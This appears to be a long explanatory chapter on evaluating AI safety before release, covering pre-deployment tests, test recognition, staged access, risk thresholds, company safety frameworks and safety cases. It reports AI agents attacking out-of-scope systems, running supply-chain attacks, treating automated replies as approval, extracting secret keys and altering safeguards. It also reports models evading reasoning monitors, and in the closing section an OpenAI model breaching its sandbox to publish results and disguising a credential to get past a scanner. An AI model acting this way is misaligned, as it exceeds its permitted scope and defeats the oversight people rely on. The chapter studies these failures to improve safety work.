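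The test conditions made this more likely. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task appear impossible without leaving its scope. However, agents sometimes left the scope even when they had what they needed for the intended solution. Because of these conditions, the 8.2% figure is a poor forecast of how often this would happen in a customer's office, but it shows that current models can sustain such behaviour without anyone asking for it.

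AISI then built a safer version of the test, in which the classifiers were again off and other models simulated the internet and the people on it. The agent received a difficult cyber task that earlier attempts had failed to complete, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results, which AISI published on 28 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had requested the attack, and the software was out of scope. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

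In OpenAI's hacking test, Sol attacked the planted server in more than half of the runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed more attacks than Sol. This may be partly because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model with the same tendency would complete fewer. But AISI also observed more unsanctioned attack activity in general from Astra. A developer that relied only on the planted server would have concluded that this kind of overreach was gone.

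The wording of the instructions had a large effect. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 earlier AISI runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. A customer can easily add such instructions, but they work only for boundaries that somebody has thought to write down.

Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, which the two older models never did. Asking first protects people only if the system waits for a person to answer. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even where it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

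### From few privileges to many

An owner can release a system in stages, giving it few privileges at first and more if it behaves well. This seems to get round the shortage of evidence. The main objection is that good behaviour with few privileges may not continue with many, because the system will have different opportunities.

Suppose that one session in 10,000 gives a system with few privileges a real chance to do serious harm, and that the system takes every such chance. It still has about a 5% probability of a clean record over 30,000 sessions, so by the usual 5% standard, such a record is only borderline evidence that a system has any restraint at all. If the same system then gets passwords and network access, and one session in 100 offers such a chance, its failure rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, although the model hasn't changed.

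The system may also face more pressure to break rules, because people grant privileges to get harder work done. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and a system that has only handled easy tasks has had little reason to break rules.

AISI made this mistake itself. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar case, in which Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after the model had passed a review. Long tasks on a live network were hard to reproduce in the time available for that review.

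Even so, training shapes habits that can extend to new situations, so some early good behaviour probably carries over, though nobody can yet say how much. Astra did better than Sol on tests that OpenAI wrote after Astra's training had ended. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to attempt more shortcuts, and concluded that training methods matter a good deal.

### When the model recognises the test

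Test behaviour is even weaker evidence of behaviour in use if the model can tell the two apart. Models now commonly recognise tests, judging by how often they mention it in their written reasoning. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same high setting. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's trustworthiness. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

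If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, only the runs in which it doesn't notice are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognises the test in 50.6% of runs, only about 1,500 of 3,000 clean runs count, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The bound could be higher still, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

A model that recognises a test may also behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking surroundings it believes are fake. Astra's reasoning in AISI's simulation often raised the possibility that its surroundings were fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the target to be simulated, we can infer much less from the 29.2% about its behaviour in the real world. But models make mistakes about this. In the Anthropic incidents, the setup described the environment to Claude as a simulation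 without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Believing it was in a test is therefore a weak defence for a system that will hold real passwords.

Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox and took some steps to hide its location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

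Much of what testers know about recognition comes from models' written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to mention incriminating facts in its reasoning and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote, scoring 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. When testers told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

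In those last tests, people instructed the model to hide something, so the results don't show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so misconduct that requires such reasoning may still leave traces. But GPT-6.2 Astra is already better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. OpenAI expects that a similar decline in how well later models can be monitored would soon leave it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

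If a monitor that relies partly on written reasoning raises fewer alarms about a newer model than an older one, the newer model may be behaving better, or it may be revealing less in its reasoning.

### More realistic tests and slower widening

Developers can respond by making tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had the new model generate that step instead. Another model simulated the tools, so the new model's actions could not damage real systems. The tasks include both the dull and the odd jobs that people assign, a mixture that a test designer would struggle to invent.

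A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, defined as actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's replays (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one replay, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, it altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. At Astra's rate, a service with 10 million sessions a day would have about 6,300 such cases daily, though OpenAI warns that internal tasks are not a direct guide to outside use.

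The replays were fairly convincing. When a judging model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without cases where either model had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that expressed recognition of the test doesn't explain the improvement. It can't rule out recognition that Astra left out of its written reasoning, and the monitor's verdicts still drew on that reasoning.

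Even with more data, replay misses opportunities that arise only with new privileges, because its tasks come from a period when staff gave older models the privileges they then thought suitable. It would also miss a scheme that develops over days, as the one in AISI's incident did, because each replay covers only the last step of a conversation.

Internal measurements could in principle detect recognition that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. OpenAI lists monitoring the model's internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating. Before relying on such a method in place of written reasoning for a release, a developer would need evidence that it works on models and situations other than those the researchers used to develop it.

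The remaining reply is to widen access slowly and watch for failures. After n sessions without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so a next stage with k times as many sessions should bring at most about 3k failures. If each stage is ten times as large as the last, the limit is about 30 failures, whether the developer is moving from a thousand sessions to ten thousand or from a million to ten million. If each stage is twice as large, the limit is about six. The developer therefore sets the number of failures it risks by choosing how fast to widen access. The Institute for Security and Technology argues on similar grounds that staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation should replace pre-release tests as the main means of control.

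This arithmetic works when a growing audience uses the system in much the same way. A new privilege brings new situations, and the count of clean sessions for those starts again at zero. The limit of 3k failures is also little reassurance if a single failure could be catastrophic or would go unnoticed.

Better tests also tend to look for failures people have already seen. AISI based its supply-chain simulation on real incidents, and calls finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". Until someone answers it, the first example of a new kind of failure may well come from a system in use, and the harm will depend on the privileges that system has at the time.

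## Setting the threshold and showing that it is met

A developer needs a threshold for how much danger to accept, which can't be determined from test results, and an argument that the system meets it. Developers use several kinds of threshold, and the same results can meet one and fail another.

### Four kinds of bar

The table shows how four kinds of bar might apply to an imaginary model that is good at attacking computer networks.

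| Kind of bar | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model needs stronger safeguards once it can do half of the hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours |
| Risk threshold | Release only if the chance that the model leads to an attack costing over $1 billion is below 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Added risk | Release if attackers could do little more with the model than with what they already have |
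| Benefit against harm | Release if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm |

Developers' policies rely mostly on capability thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits the development of new types. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, developed by a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

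OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to the announcement, a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

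Meta's "risk thresholds" contain no probabilities and work more like capability thresholds. A model reaches High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the routes to catastrophe Meta describes, such as a small group with little skill making a known weapon. Meta may then release it only with safeguards that reduce the danger to the lowest level. A model reaches Critical if it would uniquely enable such a route and safeguards can't contain it in the planned setting, or if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a catastrophe.

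A capability threshold is useful because a developer can test for it before release, without knowing who might misuse the model, and can prepare the matching safeguards early. The eight-hour rule in the table comes from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers. Before building a model that reaches this level, the developer must be able to protect its weights from most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of anyone given access to its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient, so a developer could follow the rule exactly and still leave an unacceptable danger.

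Thresholds set in words also lead to disputes. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that the company had left out safeguards its framework required against misaligned behaviour, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently over long periods, which this model had not shown. In July, OpenAI's agents reportedly worked independently for days during the Hugging Face break-in, which would seem to meet that condition.

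More exact wording is hard to get right. In February 2026, Anthropic described its threshold for AI that automates AI research as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take that to mean twice as much progress in AI or twice as much work from each researcher, and doubling the work doesn't necessarily double the progress. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant progress in AI. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research a great deal but other causes slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The clarifications are reasonable, but Anthropic made them while it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could automate research, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it was clarifying its standard or relaxing it.

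A risk threshold avoids some of this by stating a probability and a severity. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards for other products define risk in these two terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers start from the risk they will accept and derive from it the test score at which they must act and the performance they then need from their safeguards. Stating a number also makes it easier to notice when a standard has been weakened, because a change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is more obvious than a new interpretation of "severe".

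But nobody can measure the probability directly. Suppose 100 people a year would seriously try to use a model for an attack, 1% of them would get past its safeguards, and 1% of those would succeed. That makes 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If each of these three invented figures could be three times too high or too low, the estimate ranges from one successful attack in 2,700 years to one in less than four years. A limit of one in 1,000 years lies inside that range, so the estimate can't show whether the model meets it.

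Under added-risk reasoning, a developer instead considers what difference this particular release would make. METR's template exempts a model from its security rules if a more capable one is already free to download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. In its framework, Meta counts an outcome as catastrophic only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at the same scale or cost with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. This approach keeps a developer from spending effort on dangers that its decision can't affect.

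The result depends heavily on the baseline. A baseline that includes last year's AI can make every new model look harmless (see the section on capability tests). Anthropic avoids this for CB-2 by comparing the model with the best AI available in 2023. But a fixed date doesn't help when several developers release similar models at once. Suppose three companies offer equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards. Each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change little because attackers would use the other two, even though the three companies together create all of the risk.

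Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company promises to acknowledge when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little risk, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision.

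The last kind of threshold weighs benefits against harms. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in its regular risk reports whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. A threshold that counted only harm would always favour waiting, even when a model could help to find a medicine or repair a security flaw. But the developer earns money from the release and usually estimates both the benefits and the harms itself. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people, and a large enough claimed benefit can justify almost any risk. A developer could limit this last problem by first setting a maximum acceptable risk and weighing benefits only for systems that stay within it.

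### When more testing is worth the delay

Weighing benefit against harm can also help a developer decide whether to keep testing. Suppose it can release a model now or test it for another t months. Let b be the benefit lost in each month of delay, p the probability that the model has a serious fault, H the harm that the fault would cause after release, and q the probability that the extra tests would catch the fault if it exists. If the developer can repair any fault it finds at little cost, testing first pays when

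p × q × H > b × t

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 2%, q is 50%, H is $10 billion, b is $50 million and t is one and a half months. The left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $100 million and the right side is $50 million × 1.5 = $75 million, so the developer should wait.

Now suppose the tests are less suited to the fault, so q is lower. The two sides are equal when q is 37.5%, and below that the developer should release. The fault is as likely and as harmful as before, but the tests are too unlikely to find it during the delay to justify waiting. For the same reason, a developer that postpones a launch by six weeks to repeat tests the model has already passed gains much less safety than the length of the delay suggests.

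The same reasoning applies to each part of the delay. Suppose the first month of testing would have a 40% chance of catching the fault, and the last two weeks would raise this to 50%. The first month avoids $80 million of expected harm and costs $50 million. The last two weeks avoid another $20 million and cost $25 million. The full six weeks are better than no testing, but the developer would do best to stop after a month, unless it can think of a better test.

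The answer also changes with the developer's share of the harm. If customers and strangers bear 80% of it, the developer's share is only $20 million. If the developer also bears the whole $75 million cost of the delay, it releases the system, although everyone together would be better off if it waited. With these numbers, it would wait only if it bore more than 75% of the harm.

In practice, customers also lose some of the benefit when a release is late. A developer that bears 20% of the harm would still wait if it bore less than about 27% of the cost of delay, because its share would be below $20 million. Its incentive to test therefore depends on how its share of the harm compares with its share of the cost of delay. A company in a close race may lose far more from a delay than its customers do, since they can buy from a competitor.

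H also depends on the type of release. If the developer could withdraw a hosted model in time to prevent half of the harm, H would fall to $5 billion and the left side to $50 million, so the developer could release at once. With open weights, H would stay at $10 billion. Because the calculation uses averages, a 2% chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $200 million. That may be acceptable for money, but for a disaster that kills many people, it is a good reason to keep a risk threshold that no expected benefit can override.

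### How the bars have moved

A threshold protects people only if the developer keeps to it even when doing so is inconvenient. Anthropic has changed its threshold several times and has published more about its reasons than most companies have about theirs.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, issued in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. If it had kept this promise, it would have set the next threshold before it knew how its next models would score.

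In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not fully defined ASL-4. Anthropic answered that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. In 2023, Anthropic had also promised detailed "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to a threshold, but the policy did not include them.

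Anthropic had dropped the promise that March. It explained in the policy's changelog that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in separate levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete accepted that a company may update its policy in light of new information, but objected that Anthropic's main version history didn't flag the change, which Anthropic discussed in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. Anthropic's explanation is a fair argument against numbered levels, but a weaker one against writing the next tests in advance, because a company can do that for each capability separately.

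Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. Version 3, a much larger revision published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry standard if other companies don't.

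It now commits itself to delays only for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, and only in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

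If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where it could neither show that the danger was low nor prove that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels were more than any single company could provide. For example, it cited a RAND report that found that protecting a model from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require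 help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic considers this likely enough to prepare for, but does not claim that it has happened yet.

Before version 3 appeared, Stelling and colleagues warned that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure their risk against that of competitors. The new policy is open to that criticism. In a close race, no company has clear evidence of a significant lead, so the commitment to delay doesn't apply when commercial pressure is strongest. Several companies with similar policies could all go ahead, each citing the others as justification.

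On the other hand, a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and a company that admits what it won't do at least lets others plan accurately. Anthropic's argument is strongest for safeguards so expensive that a company would have to stop competing to build them. It doesn't justify skipping cheap ones, and Anthropic doesn't use it that way. The company reports that ASL-3 protections proved feasible at reasonable cost, and it plans to maintain or improve them whatever others do.

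OpenAI's requirements have changed as well. In 2025, it reserved the option to adjust them if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk didn't increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after the break-in and the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Revising a framework after such events makes sense, but it meant that OpenAI was changing its rules while deciding what to do with a model they applied to.

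### How the published frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the risk management group SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The table shows the scores by subject.

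| Subject | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible harms | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The right-hand column suggests that companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, so the problem there seems to be a lack of will. In analysis and evaluation, even the best practices combined reach only 39%, which may mean that developers don't yet know how to do it well. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

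Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, and several promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them. An outsider reading such a framework can't predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues therefore consider the frameworks more useful for a company's own learning than for holding it to account.

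The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score better than a careful one with a vague framework. Scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a company might lose points for managing risk differently from that proposal. The scores are about a year old, and Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the frameworks that were scored. But version 3 of Anthropic's policy still contains no numerical limit on risk, and Meta's newer framework still lets development of a Critical model continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

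### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It consists of a claim the developer wants to show, evidence such as test results and records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Test reports usually leave out the argument. For example, if testers report finding no jailbreak in 500 hours, readers still need to know why 500 hours was long enough.

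Anthropic has moved in this direction. It found lists of required safeguards too rigid for future models and now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. For CB-1, for example, the developer should make a strong case that using the model or stealing its weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This allows for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but it also leaves more room for disagreement. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good assessment.

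Stelling and colleagues list three main types of argument. An inability argument is that the system can't cause the harm. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system were able to cause it. An alignment argument is that the system is unlikely to try to cause the harm, so people can trust it with the ability.

Inability arguments are the simplest because they don't depend on the system's intentions or on how well anyone supervises it, but they stop working as models become more capable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model was still below the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. But this was becoming harder to show with confidence, and the assessments were more subjective than Anthropic liked, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

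Control arguments can support the release of a much stronger system, but they depend on people and software continuing to work as intended. They also have to cover every route by which the harm could happen. For example, a filter on the public service doesn't stop an employee with direct access to the model from causing the harm.

Alignment arguments would allow the most freedom, since a system that never attempts harm needs little supervision. They are also the hardest to support, because the evidence comes from behaviour in tests that the system may recognise. Anthropic expects that, at first, the argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage can rest mainly on their inability to do it. Later, the argument will probably need to combine restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the systems don't tend to deceive people.

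### A safety case for one widening of access

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer offers a coding agent to 20 firms and wants to offer it to 200. A serious incident here means a harmful, unrequested change that gets into a firm's working software.

The claim is that if 200 firms use this version of the agent for 30 days with its current privileges, the expected number of serious incidents will be less than one.

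**Argument and evidence.**

- *Inability:* the agent can't get around the approval system by breaking into it. In repeated simulations with all the tools it will have, it failed at a step that skilled human helpers couldn't get it past either.
- *Control:* no change goes into use until an employee of the firm approves it. When testers planted 500 harmful changes, employees caught 490.
- *Alignment:* the agent rarely attempts a harmful change. The 20 firms ran 300,000 sessions in the past 30 days, and the developer's monitor found no such attempt.

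By the 3/n rule from the section on behaviour, 300,000 sessions without an attempt put the rate of attempts below about 1 in 100,000. Two hundred firms would run about 3 million sessions, so the developer should expect at most 30 attempts. If employees miss 2% of them, as they did in the test, it should expect at most 0.6 incidents, so the claim seems to hold.

Suppose a reviewer asks how the developer knows that there were no attempts. The developer tests its monitor with planted attempts, and the monitor catches only half of them. This doubles the upper limit on the rate, so there could be 60 attempts and 1.2 incidents, and the claim fails. The developer can either improve the monitor or expand from 20 firms to only 100. With half as many sessions as planned, the limits fall back to 30 attempts and 0.6 incidents.

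The example shows why a case may need more than one type of argument. The record of good behaviour is still consistent with dozens of attempts, and a 2% error rate means little without an estimate of how many attempts employees will face. Together, the two can support the claim. The inability argument also matters, because the error rate would be irrelevant if the agent could bypass the approval system.

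The reviewer should also question the simplifications. The planted changes may have been easier to spot than real ones, and employees may approve changes more quickly once they get used to the agent. The new firms may give it different work, and sessions within one firm aren't independent.

Timing matters too. In their trial of a safety case for an imaginary robotics company with an AI coding agent, Barrett and colleagues considered the time between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in capability during the period the case covers, and code already in products the company has shipped. Shipped code complicates the example above, because a developer can withdraw its agent in an hour, but the agent's code may stay in customers' products for years.

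A safety case applies only to the use and setting in its claim. If a firm lets the agent approve its own changes, the control argument no longer holds, and the developer has to make a new case even though the model is the same. A customer that builds the agent into its own product also needs a new case, and would want to use the developer's evidence about the model. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently provide safety cases that customers can build on.

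### Safety cases as a condition for going further

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to present a safety case before continuing frontier training. Developers would then have to make the case earlier than release, which matters for dangers that arise inside the company. By November, OpenAI had also made safety cases part of its own process, with a safety review before a model advances to each stage.

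On 30 November, OpenAI called on the leading developers to adopt common limits, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Each developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold. To pass the first threshold, it would have to show that it could monitor its systems' behaviour well enough. Another limit would restrict how much more intelligent than people a system may be, and developers could raise that limit as safety measures and human abilities improve.

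Common rules would address the problem behind version 3 of Anthropic's policy, because a careful company would no longer fall behind by waiting. They work only if every serious competitor accepts them and somebody can judge the cases by the same standard.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. It considers perplexity the closest thing to an IQ for models, to be used alongside other tests. Once developers have agreed on the text and the method, the score is hard to dispute. But it wouldn't show whether a model had become better at poetry or at breaking into networks, so developers would still need tests for specific dangers. OpenAI also acknowledges that a measure of intelligence can't guarantee that people can control the system.

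### Arguing for a decision already made

One objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually know which conclusion their employer wants. They can select the tests that went well, dismiss a failure as atypical, and stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. This can happen without dishonesty, because a person who has to write a case for release will naturally spend more time on reasons for it than on reasons against it.

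Barrett and colleagues add two newer concerns. Developers are under pressure to decide quickly, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and they increasingly use AI to write their documents. A good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. An AI system can now produce a coherent case that no one at the company fully understands.

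As with capability tests, a simple remedy is to decide on the claim, and on which findings would defeat it, before the results come in. In the example of the coding agent, the developer had set the limit at less than one expected incident. Without that limit, it could have responded to the failed monitor test by deciding that 1.2 incidents were acceptable.

The developer can also appoint people to argue the other side. Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the people making a claim set out the case for it, the case against it, and the doubts that remain. They must also list their simplifications, explain why each is close enough to the truth for this decision, and account for any conflict between their conclusion and outsiders' findings. This would have exposed the coding agent's weak monitor earlier if the people looking for objections had had enough time and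 access.

The most unusual remedy is to test whether the person making the decision understands the case. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. They should also write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. An examiner might ask the executive in charge of the coding agent what would happen if the monitor caught only a quarter of all attempts. The answer is up to 120 attempts and 2.4 incidents among the 200 firms. An executive who can neither work this out nor find someone who can isn't ready to approve the release.

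The team tried its method on two scenarios, the robotics company and the much broader argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that they could apply it to both, and that trying to justify their understanding led them to change the system and the decision as well as the document. The results are encouraging but preliminary, since the researchers judged their own method and have not yet given the proposed tests to any decision-maker.

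These remedies make it harder to argue carelessly for a release, but they can't stop people from wanting a particular answer. They also depend on sound evidence. Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers will have to account for the possibility that those systems have manipulated key evidence. The argument for trusting a model might then depend partly on that model's own work.

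## The first release: use inside the developer's own company

A new system is first released when the developer's own staff start using it. Nobody outside the company can sign up for it, but it has left the sandbox and started to act on real files, accounts and machines.

Few people use the system at this stage, but it can have more access than any customer would grant. To be much use to an AI company, a coding agent has to read the company's source code and run experiments on its computers, often with an employee's credentials. The code includes the methods for training the next model, and nearby machines may hold the weights of the current one. A mistake by the developer's own agent could therefore damage a model that millions of people will later use, whereas a mistake by a customer's agent usually damages that customer's work.

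Safeguards may also be weaker inside the company. Classifiers that screen for malicious strangers can seem unnecessary among colleagues, and researchers need versions that don't refuse requests for their tests. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, think it plausible that companies use internal systems with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but they found no public evidence either way. Outsiders can't check, because companies usually don't tell them about internal use.

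### Why tests before public release come too late

Manufacturers test cars and toys before selling them because the main danger is to the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why this is a poor pattern for powerful AI. Before a model is released, thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and it may pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to machines outside the company. Tests run after staff have used a model for months can't prevent harm that occurred during those months.

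Switching a model off ends the danger from misuse and from the model itself, but thieves can still take the stored weights. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. METR says they should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, secure the weights and monitor what the model does. It also wants them to disclose dangerous capabilities of unreleased models and protect whistleblowers, though it accepts that some secrecy helps security. It would still keep the tests before public release, since these can prevent a good deal of misuse by customers.

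Stix and colleagues add an economic reason to worry about internal use. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so a system that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. The company with the best system could then pull further ahead, and might sell less to outsiders to protect its lead. The report recommends that companies:

- extend their frontier safety frameworks to internal use, and test beforehand for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend;
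- decide who may use the strongest systems and for what, with levels of access that depend on need and possibly on security clearance;
- set up a technical team to monitor internal use and a board to oversee decisions about it;
- write a system card before internal deployment, and share the critical information with cleared staff and government agencies;
- plan with governments for emergencies.

These proposals draw on rules for pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which apply well before anything reaches a customer. Levels of access are probably the easiest to adopt, since companies already restrict who can see sensitive code. A board is harder to get right, because it may add little if its members all answer to the executive who wants the system in use.

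### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and allowed only limited, monitored use by its staff. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused this use after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions.

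In one internal evaluation, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and published its method.

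OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The harm was slight, because the model had only published a better way to schedule training. But OpenAI couldn't take the method back, and it couldn't have taken back confidential data if the model had published that instead.

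In another case, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful answers privately. It tried to get those answers from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner recognised a credential and blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. The company's controls judged actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

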